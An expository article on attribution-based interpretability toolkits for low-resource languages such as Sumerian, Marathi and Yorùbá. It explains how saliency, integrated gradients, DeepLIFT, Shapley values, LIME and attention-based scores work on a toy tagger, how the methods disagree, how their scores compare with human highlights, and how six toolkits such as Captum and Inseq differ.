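# Interpretability toolkits for low-resource languages: checking model attributions against human ones

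## Low-resource languages and two kinds of attribution

An interpretability toolkit is software for working out how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Many toolkits for language models use attribution, which scores each piece of the input by how much it contributed to one output. In *How Low is Too Low?*, Bansal, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) put together such a toolkit, InterpretLR, for languages with very little data. They used it on models for Sumerian, which scribes in ancient Iraq wrote from around 2900 BC, and set its scores alongside words that people had marked as important. Researchers have since compared machine scores with human marks in living languages too, and they disagree about what a match proves.

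### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few labelled examples or few translated sentences to train a model on. Researchers apply the term loosely. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) reports that papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, have used it or a similar term for 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Marathi has more than 83 million, but *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Ingle, Ghode and colleagues, 2026) still counts it as low-resource because it has few annotated texts and few models of its own. Sometimes the shortage is partly due to how researchers classify data. Malay scores poorly in Massoud and Ahmadi's index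 because most of the relevant data is classified as Indonesian.

That index rates 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their grammars, dictionaries, text collections, models, translated text and benchmarks (standard test sets). Nearly three-quarters score below 10. Linguists have written at least one grammar for 2,964 of the languages, but only 210 appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks that Massoud and Ahmadi counted.

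The kind of data shortage that matters depends on the task. Training a model to tag names or parts of speech requires sentences labeled by hand or with some automatic help. Mahesh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER*, used a collection of news sentences in eleven Indian languages, with 985,787 training sentences for Hindi and 10,266 for Assamese. The Assamese test set has 51 sentences, too few for a reliable score. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports how noisy scores on a small test can be. Accuracy on a 100-item test in Igbo moved by up to 16 points between one saved version of a model and the next. Many languages lack even that much labeled data. Wolof is the only language of Senegal with published data for tagging names and parts of speech, according to *Opportunities and Challenges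 of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026).

A translation model needs parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Massoud and Ahmadi found some for 690 languages in the nine open collections they checked. A language can have a fair amount of ordinary text but little parallel text. Bansal and colleagues had 1.43 million phrases of Sumerian on its own, 88,460 phrases with an English translation, and only 10,520 translated phrases from the administrative records on which they tested their models. Most of the phrases have five words or fewer.

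Readers can also be scarce, and money does not always fix that. Sumerian has no native speakers, and Bansal and colleagues point out that people do not yet fully understand the language. Even where speakers are plentiful, trained annotators may be few. Yorùbá has over 50 million speakers, yet the three annotators who labelled names in Yorùbá sentences for *YoNER* (Falola, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) were all among the paper's authors. They agreed well on whether a given word belonged to a name, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.71 and 0.88 across five kinds of text. This measure of agreement allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. On whole names, where the boundaries also had to match, it fell to between 0.30 and 0.61. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators of translations is also much lower on low-resource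 language pairs and on fine-grained error marks. Marking the words that justify a label is probably less strictly defined than either of these tasks, and it depends on the same few people.

### How well current models do

Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have improved quickly in low-resource languages but still perform worse in them than in high-resource ones. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three judge models scored how much of the meaning survived. The team converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In ten low-resource languages, including Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over the period, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for high-resource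 languages ended at 0.85.

The gap was wider in a harder test by Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026). In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, they translated each English text through four languages in a row and then back into English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced an acceptable result 97.0% of the time on chains of high-resource languages and 59.2% of the time on the two chains that included low-resource languages. Its rate was 78.5% on the chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and 40.0% on the one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model scored 32.0% across those two chains, though all of Gemini's competitors in this test were open-weight models.

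For tagging, a small model trained on the task often still beats a large one that is only prompted. Ingle and colleagues trained a Marathi name tagger that reached an F1 of 0.91, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a tagger misses names and when it marks words that are not names. The best LLM they prompted, a version of Gemini, reached 0.69, but they gave the LLMs no examples, which probably lowered their scores. Mahesh and colleagues also found small trained taggers ahead in ten of their eleven languages, but only against LLMs of three billion parameters or fewer. The order can reverse when labels are very scarce. *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero, 2026) used 5,000 labelled words each for Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, compared with roughly 25,000 labelled sentences for Marathi. LLMs with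 some examples in the prompt mostly beat a small network trained on all 5,000 words. In *AfriSUD* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single example, tagged between 70% and 90% of words correctly for part of speech, depending on the African language.

Small trained models therefore remain in use. They also suit attribution because researchers can inspect the internal calculations of a model they have trained, while the owners of most commercial LLMs don't allow such access.

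### From words to numbers and back

Sequence labelling gives each word in a sentence a label, such as its part of speech or the type of name it belongs to. In the invented sentence "Sidney Bell sold the barley in Florence", a name tagger should label "Sidney" B-PER (the beginning of a person's name), "Bell" I-PER (inside the same name) and "Florence" B-LOC (the beginning of a place name). Everything else gets O, for outside any name. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues formally define the input as a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ and the output as a sequence of labels y₁ to yₙ. In their definition, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the sum of log P(y | x; θ) over all the labelled sentences, which raises the probability that the model gives to the correct labels.

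Translation has no such one-to-one pairing. Bansal and colleagues show a tablet with the line *szu ba-an-ti*, translated as "did receive". On its own, *szu* means "hand". The two Sumerian words together mean "receive", and neither of them stands for "did".

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones break into subwords, so "barley" might become "bar" and "ley". Words in languages that contributed little text to the list tend to break into many more pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared the tokenizers of eleven model families and found that Yorùbá needed about 1.4 to 2.6 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic about 2.5 to 9.7 times as many. This complicates any comparison with a human reader, who marks whole words, because somebody must combine the toolkit's token scores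 into word scores. Even the word is not always a natural unit. In the Syriac texts that Vidal-Gorène and colleagues used for training, about 42% of written words hold more than one grammatical unit, such as a preposition fused to its noun.

The model next looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) adjusted during training. An encoder, a stack of processing layers, then mixes information between positions, so the numbers for "Florence" come to depend on whether "in" or "Aunt" came before it. In a tagger, one last layer turns each token's numbers into a probability for every possible label.

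An encoder-decoder model, a common design for translation, adds a second stack that generates the output one token at a time. At each step, the decoder uses the encoded source sentence and the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) contrasts this design with encoder-only models such as BERT, the basis of many taggers, and with decoder-only models such as GPT-4, which generate text without a separate encoder. Encoder-decoder models are still used for low-resource languages. For Tigrinya, a Semitic language, *LLM Probe* (2026) found that they generally translated better than decoder-only models.

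A model's design determines which decisions a researcher can ask about. A tagger makes one decision for each input token, while a translation model makes one for each output token. Each translation decision has its own scores over the source sentence, so the full attribution is a grid of output tokens by source tokens.

### One sentence, marked twice

A model attribution is a score for each input token for how much it contributed to one output of the model. A human attribution, called a highlight or a rationale in many papers, is the set of input words that a person marks as the basis for a label or a translated word. Suppose the tagger has labelled "Florence" as a place. The table uses invented numbers to show what a toolkit might return for that decision, and what a person might mark when asked why "Florence" is a place here and not a woman's name.

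| Token | Label from the tagger | Model attribution for the label on "Florence" | Human attribution for the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidney | B-PER | 0.02 | |
| Bell | I-PER | 0.01 | |
| sold | O | 0.04 | |
| the | O | 0.01 | |
| barley | O | 0.04 | |
| in | O | 0.03 | marked |
| Florence | B-LOC | 0.45 | marked |
| . | O | 0.40 | |

Both columns give weight to "Florence". The person also marked "in", which makes sense because it suggests that Florence is a city here and not a woman. The toolkit gave "in" almost no weight and put 0.40 on the full stop, which looks like a mistake.

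The odd-looking scores may still describe the tagger correctly. If nearly every training sentence with a place name ended in that name, the tagger could have learned a crude rule that a capitalised word just before a full stop is a place. This could be tested by changing the sentence to "Sidney Bell sold the barley for Florence." A tagger using the rule would again label Florence a place, this time wrongly.

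Such an explanation can be judged on its plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible it looks to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. For the tagger with the full-stop rule, the scores in the table are faithful but implausible. Suppose a second toolkit, run on the same tagger, put all the weight on "in" and "Florence". Its explanation would match the human marks exactly but would be wrong about the tagger, which did not use "in". This plausible but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous of the two, because nobody who saw it would think to try the sentence with "for". Palikhe and colleagues describe the tension between plausibility and faithfulness as familiar across many types of model, and argue that the size and design of language models make it worse.

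In a well-studied language, a large and varied test set would probably expose the full-stop rule without attribution, but fifty-one news sentences might not, particularly if they too tend to end in place names. Research on explanation offers limited help. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) found that the literature is skewed against low-resource languages and often simply applies off-the-shelf methods to them. It also identified faithfulness as a critical challenge for attribution.

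An expert's marks are easy to collect as a substitute, since one Assyriologist could mark fifty lines in an afternoon or two, but their overlap with the toolkit's scores is hard to interpret. High overlap could mean that the tagger relies on the words a specialist would rely on, or only that the attribution method tends to pick out sensible-looking words, whether or not the tagger uses them. Low overlap could come from a bad rule in the tagger, an error in the attribution method, or an expert who marked too little or misread the line, which is a real possibility in Sumerian. It is therefore unclear whether the expert's marks test the model or only whether the explanation looks plausible.

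## How attribution methods score the words of a sentence

The scores in the table for "Florence" were invented. A toolkit computes real scores with one of about ten standard methods, and two methods can give the same word very different scores for the same prediction, even when both are calculated correctly. How closely the scores match an expert's marks therefore depends partly on which method the toolkit used.

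Every method starts from one output of the model, usually a single number F(x), such as the probability that a tagger assigns to B-LOC for "Florence" in the input x. Many methods also need a reference input, x′, that represents the absence of information. For text, this is often a row of padding tokens (meaningless filler) or all-zero embeddings.

To compare the methods, suppose a toy tagger labels a capitalised word as a place if the sentence contains "in" or "city". Let x₁ be 1 if "in" is present and 0 if not, and define x₂ the same way for "city". The score for the place label is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), which is 0 with neither word, 1 with either and still 1 with both. "She sold barley in the city of Florence" contains both, so the input is (1, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0). A person asked for the evidence would probably mark both words. *Learning Important Features Through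 Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show where simpler methods fail.

### Saliency and input times gradient

Saliency scores an input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly:

sᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed gradient saliency for image classifiers. A pixel scores high if a small change to it would change the output a lot. Computing the scores takes one forward pass through the network, which produces the output, and one backward pass, which yields the gradient for every input at once. Training uses the same backward pass, so any deep-learning library can compute the scores.

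In a language model, each number in a token's embedding has its own gradient, and researchers must combine these gradients into one score for the token. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. This score is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against the label.

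Saliency fails on the toy tagger when the input is (1, 1). The two clues add up to 2, well past the point where the output stops rising, so a slight change in either clue doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input itself:

sᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly what that input added to the total. This takes as much computation as saliency, but the toy tagger's scores are still 0 because its gradients are 0. The scores can also jump when an input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). The score is 0 at x = 9.99 but 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the gradient is 1 and the output is only 0.01.

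### Integrated gradients and the step count

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around saturation by averaging the gradient over a whole series of inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and collects the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

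Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real input. In the toy example, the line passes through the points (α, α), and the output rises until α reaches 0.5, then stays flat. Each word's gradient is therefore 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the word's input, 1 − 0, gives each word a score of 0.5.

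These scores add up to 1, which is also the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). That is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores must sum to the change in output between the reference input and the real one. Saliency and input times gradient don't guarantee this. In the toy example, their scores sum to 0 while the output changes by 1.

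Software cannot usually solve the integral exactly, so it takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages them:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each point is at the far end of its step, hence the name right-endpoint sum. Three steps are too few for the toy tagger:

| Step | Point on the line | x₁ + x₂ | Gradient for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1 |
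| 2 | (2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The average gradient is one third, so each word scores one third and the total is two thirds. Completeness requires a total of 1, so the error can be detected without knowing the right scores. The total rises to 0.80 with five steps, 0.95 with 21 and 0.98 with 51.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output was highly nonlinear. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, can return the gap between the total and the true difference as a "convergence delta", which PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes as an approximation error for each input. The check matters because Bansal and colleagues found no single step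 count that was best for all their Sumerian inputs.

The individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, because an excess on one word can cancel a shortfall on another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, would also sum to 1. The check works only on the signed values for each embedding number, because the scores no longer have to add up to the expected total once the software has taken the L2 norm.

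Sundararajan and colleagues rule out a split such as 0.9 and 0.1 by also requiring symmetry, which means that two inputs with the same value and the same role must get the same score. They argued that, among methods that follow a single path from reference to input, only integrated gradients satisfies this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies other sets of conditions that do single the method out. The formula is unaffected, but the case for preferring it depends on which conditions a user finds compelling.

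### DeepLIFT and layer conductance

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, avoids the many steps. It runs the network on the reference input and on the real input, records how much each internal unit changed, and passes the credit for the change in output back through the layers. If Δt is the change in the output and C(Δxᵢ, Δt) is the part credited to input i, the scores must satisfy

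Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

This is completeness under another name. Between layers, the method uses multipliers, m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt)/Δx. A multiplier resembles a gradient but covers the whole change from the reference. To carry credit back through a layer of units yⱼ, the software computes

m(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) × m(Δyⱼ, Δt)

The toy tagger can be written as a small network that computes u = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = max(0, u), then f = 1 − h. Going from the reference to the real input, u falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0. Since h changes half as much as u, the multiplier for that stage is ½. The multipliers for the stages before and after it are both −1. The product of all three multipliers is ½, so each word scores 0.5, and one backward pass is enough to compute both scores.

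Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's shortcut can produce different scores for two networks with identical outputs for every possible input, because ratios of large changes do not multiply through a network as reliably as gradients do. They regard this as a fault. It is less clearly a fault when a researcher wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer, since the two networks reach it differently. But the researcher would still need a reason to trust that DeepLIFT's scores reflect that difference accurately.

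Layer conductance applies integrated gradients to the inside of the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit y as the share of the attribution that flows through it:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are taken at points along the same straight line. Over any one layer, the conductances of all units sum to F(x) − F(x′). In the toy tagger, the words affect the output only through unit u, so its conductance is 1, with half coming from each word. A researcher can add up the conductances of the units at one token's position to get a score for that position in each layer, and so see where in the network it matters. These scores are harder to compare with human marks than input scores are, because by the upper layers the activations at the position of "Florence" also carry information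 from "in" and "city".

Conductance needs as many steps as integrated gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their code scaled poorly. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then proved that a unit's total conductance equals the integrated gradient computed directly on the hidden layer, which allowed a faster implementation.

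### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

The remaining ways to score an input word don't use gradients. A researcher can remove words and run the model again, which works on any model that returns a probability, even if its internal calculations are inaccessible.

Occlusion, or feature ablation, removes one word at a time:

sᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion scores a word by how much the label's score drops when the word is removed, which is easy to explain to an expert. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with images, covering one part of the picture at a time and observing the classifier's output. But occlusion also fails on the toy tagger. Either "in" or "city" is enough for a score of 1, so removing just one of them doesn't change the score. Occlusion therefore gives both words 0, even though they are the only words the tagger relies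 on.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by removing words in every possible combination. If S is any set of words that leaves out word i, and n is the number of words, then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

The formula amounts to adding the words to an empty sentence in every possible order and averaging how much the output rises when word i is added. The toy sentence has two orders. If "in" is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so "in" gets 1. If "in" is added second, "city" has already raised the output to 1, so "in" gets 0. The average for "in" is 0.5, as it is for "city".

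In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered scores that add up over words that are either present or absent. They proved that Shapley values are the only such scores that meet three conditions. The scores plus a starting value for the empty input must equal the model's output. Absent words must score 0. If a change to the model makes a word contribute at least as much as before in every combination, the word's score must not fall. Integrated gradients also use points between present and absent, so their uniqueness argument does not contradict this one.

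*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that exact Shapley values for n inputs require 2ⁿ values of the model's expected output, which is more than a million for a sentence of 20 words. Toolkits therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. One version, given in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), picks a random word order and a random other text, keeps the words that come before word i in that order, and fills the later places from the other text. It then measures the difference that word i makes and averages over many draws. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that a paired form of sampling gives exact results if no more than two inputs interact at a time. Pairing each order with its reverse would give the exact values for the toy example with a single pair.

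LIME also deletes words at random, but it fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, look for the linear model g that comes closest to the real model F on altered versions z of the sentence:

minimise Σ_z π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the altered sentence and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows, so versions closer to the original count for more. The user caps the number of words g may use, and each word's weight in g is its score.

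LIME has no completeness guarantee. Fitting a line with equal weights to all four versions of the toy sentence gives each word 0.5 but adds a starting value of 0.25, so the line predicts 1.25 for the full sentence when the true output is 1. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that fix this. For a version that keeps k of the n words, they are

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty sentence, which forces the line through both, and the fitted scores are then the Shapley values. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

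LIME can be useful even without the guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that one of its decisions rested partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The implausible score was useful here, as it was with the full-stop rule.

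### Attention weights and value zeroing

Most current language models are transformers, which mix information between words through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1, and d is the length of the lists. The model then builds the new representation of token i from the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A researcher can read the weights off a single forward pass without extra computation, but there are many of them. The Marian translation models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied have eight sets of weights, called heads, in each of six encoder and six decoder layers. The researchers averaged over layers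 and heads to get one map.

The weights also leave out much of what the model does. A token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is close to zero, and further processing in each layer can change the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports a test on English sentences in which a single word determines the correct grammatical form. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". With the verb hidden, BERT chose the correct form in 96% of cases across several kinds of sentence. Raw attention weights identified the decisive word less well than random scores did. No other word could have told BERT the answer, so this is much stronger evidence against attention weights than a mismatch with an expert's opinion would be.

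The same paper proposes value zeroing. It sets the value of token j to zero, keeps all queries and keys as they were, and measures how far the representation of token i moves:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ without j, x̃ᵢ)

Here x̃ᵢ is the representation of token i at the end of the layer, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Value zeroing found the decisive words better than the other methods in the layer-by-layer comparison. Studies such as *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) repeat the step for every token in the context and every layer. However, the scores measure influence on a representation, and a word could change the representation of "Florence" a lot without changing its label.

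### What the methods cost

The table shows how much computation each method needs to explain one decision, such as one label. The figures for the first seven methods follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, and the last column assumes a sentence of 20 tokens.

| Method | Runs of the model | Toy tagger's scores | Runs for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1, forward and backward | 0 and 0 | 1 |
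| Input times gradient | 1, forward and backward | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1, forward and backward | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 per step, forward and backward | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 with 50 steps |
| Layer conductance | 1 per step, forward and backward | 1 for the hidden unit | 50 with 50 steps |
| Occlusion | 1 per token, forward only | 0 and 0 | 20 |
| Shapley sampling | tokens × sampled orders, forward only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 500 with 25 orders |
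| LIME | 1 per altered sentence, forward only | 0.5 and 0.5, with equal weights | 1,000 with 1,000 samples |
| Attention weights | 1, forward only | none | 1 |
| Value zeroing | about 1 per token, forward only | none | about 20 |

DeepLIFT's single run includes both the real input and the reference input. Attention weights and value zeroing have no scores for the toy tagger because it has no attention.

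An attribution method that is too slow for a large English collection may be practical for a small low-resource one, such as a few thousand short lines from clay tablets. For example, computing the exact Shapley values of a five-word line of Sumerian takes only 32 runs of the model if the software removes whole words rather than subwords.

### Taggers and translation models

A tagger needs a separate attribution for every label, since the scores for "Florence" as B-LOC don't explain why "Sidney" is B-PER. A sentence of eight tokens has eight attributions, each with eight scores, for a total of 64. Bansal and colleagues therefore show the scores for one tagged word in each of their tagging examples. The person who marks the evidence must also mark the clues to one label at a time.

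For a translation model, let F_j be the probability of output word j, given the source sentence and the earlier output words. Scoring every source word i for every output word j gives a matrix with entries A_ij. The earlier output words are also inputs, so they need scores too. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) built a toolkit, *Inseq*, that computes both sets of scores. In one of their examples, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "The teacher loses *his* job". They scored this translation using input times gradient.

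| Word produced | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De (output) | leraar (output) | verliest (output) | zijn (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
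| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Each row gives the scores for one Dutch word. The right-hand part is a triangle because a word can depend only on the Dutch words before it. In the row for *zijn* ("his"), "her" has the highest score, as a human translator would expect, and "teacher" scores only 0.03. These source scores don't explain why the model got the pronoun wrong, but the right-hand part suggests a reason. *Leraar*, a male teacher, scores 0.13 there, so the model may have chosen the masculine pronoun to fit a noun it had already written.

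This complicates the comparison with people, because a human who links each translated word to its source words marks only the left-hand part of the matrix. The human reference therefore cannot show when the model gets a word mainly from its own earlier output. Sarti and colleagues' software lets the user leave out the earlier output words, which suits a comparison with word alignments but hides those words' influence on the model. The user can also supply a translation and score its words instead of the model's own. The scores then show what affected the probability of words that the model might never have chosen.

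The amount of computation also grows with the number of output tokens. With the 100 to 1,000 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues used for translation, a 20-token output takes 2,000 to 20,000 forward and backward runs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues worked with 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs, and they left out many word-removal methods because these would have taken too long to run.

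### How far the methods disagree

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured how closely different methods agree when ranking the words of a text. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five English classification tasks and applied six methods to 500 test texts from each. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings. The table shows the lowest and highest average tau among the five tasks for some pairs of methods.

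| Pair of methods | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Grad-SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients and samples points and reference inputs at random, yet even these two methods agree only moderately. If there are no ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.55 means that two methods put about 78% of word pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.11 means they do so for about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

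These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because tau counts every pair of words, including pairs that hardly matter to the model and whose order may be little more than noise. But Krishna and others, whom Neely and colleagues cite, looked at only the top-ranked inputs and still found considerable disagreement. Neely and colleagues found better agreement on an older, simpler type of network. None of their tasks involved tagging, translation or a low-resource language, so the exact values may not apply there.

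Disagreement between attribution methods can change a study's conclusion. Sarti and colleagues gave a Turkish-to-English model 49 sentences of the form "O bir ...", each with a different occupation. The Turkish pronoun *o* has no gender, and the model chose "she" only five times. The researchers tested whether the occupation word counted for more in the choice of pronoun when one sex dominated the job, according to US labour statistics. The correlation was statistically significant with saliency (0.25) and input times gradient (0.22), but not with integrated gradients (0.09).

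Such differences arise partly because the methods measure different things. Saliency measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion measures the effect of deleting one word. Shapley values average over many deletions, and value zeroing doesn't use the label. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the reference to the input and so determines the output. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both are present. Occlusion gives each input 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the answer from integrated gradients, their own method, to the Shapley one is somewhat subjective.

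Methods can also differ in how they represent a missing word. They may replace it with a zero embedding, a padding token or a random word from another text, and the model may produce odd outputs for any of these because its training included no such input. Using too few steps or samples adds error, as does the way the software combines embedding values into one score per word.

No method can therefore serve as the standard for the others, and Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging attention weights by their agreement with other methods. They suggest trying several methods and asking people which explanations fit human intuition for the task. This is a reasonable way to find explanations that users will accept, but it selects for plausibility. With the toy tagger, a person who had marked "in" and "city" would prefer integrated gradients and reject occlusion, even though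 occlusion's zeros are also correct, because deleting either word alone doesn't change the label.

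## What the toolkits do, and the settings that change their output

Two teams can apply the same attribution method to the same model and sentence and still get different scores. Each method leaves some steps unspecified, such as how to combine the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, and toolkits handle these steps differently. The settings therefore affect any comparison with an expert's marks.

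### Six toolkits compared

Captum works with any model written in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. Inseq takes many of its methods from Captum and applies them to models that generate text. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for comparing several methods on one text classifier. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the six, covers classifiers and text generators. The Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT, is a visual interface for exploring a model's behaviour on a whole dataset. Thermostat is mainly a collection of ready-made attributions for standard text classifiers, so it offers little to a team that has trained its own model for a new language.

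| Tool | Attribution methods | Word tagging | Encoder-decoder translation | Built-in tests of the scores | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Gradient methods, DeepLIFT, layer conductance, occlusion, Shapley values | With the user's own code | With the user's own code | Infidelity and sensitivity | Version 0.9.0 out by May 2026 |
| Inseq | Gradient methods, DeepLIFT, attention weights, occlusion, LIME, value zeroing | No | Yes | None | Version 0.7.0, February 2026 |
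| Ferret | Gradient methods, SHAP, LIME | Shown in the documentation, release unclear | Planned | Three for faithfulness, three for agreement with human marks | Last code change September 2024 |
| Interpreto | Eleven, including gradient methods, LIME and occlusion | Not listed | Not for attribution | Insertion and deletion | Version 0.4.20 out by May 2026 |
| LIT | Several, including integrated gradients | With a custom wrapper | With a custom wrapper | None for attribution | Dates from 2020 |
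| Thermostat | Ready-made scores from several methods | No | No | None | Dates from 2021 |

Word tagging has the weakest support. In toolkit documentation, "classification" usually means assigning one label to a whole text. Interpreto's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs* lists only two model types for its attribution methods, classifiers of that kind and decoder-only generators. Interpreto supports encoder-decoder models only in a separate part of the software, which looks for recurring patterns in a model's internal activations.

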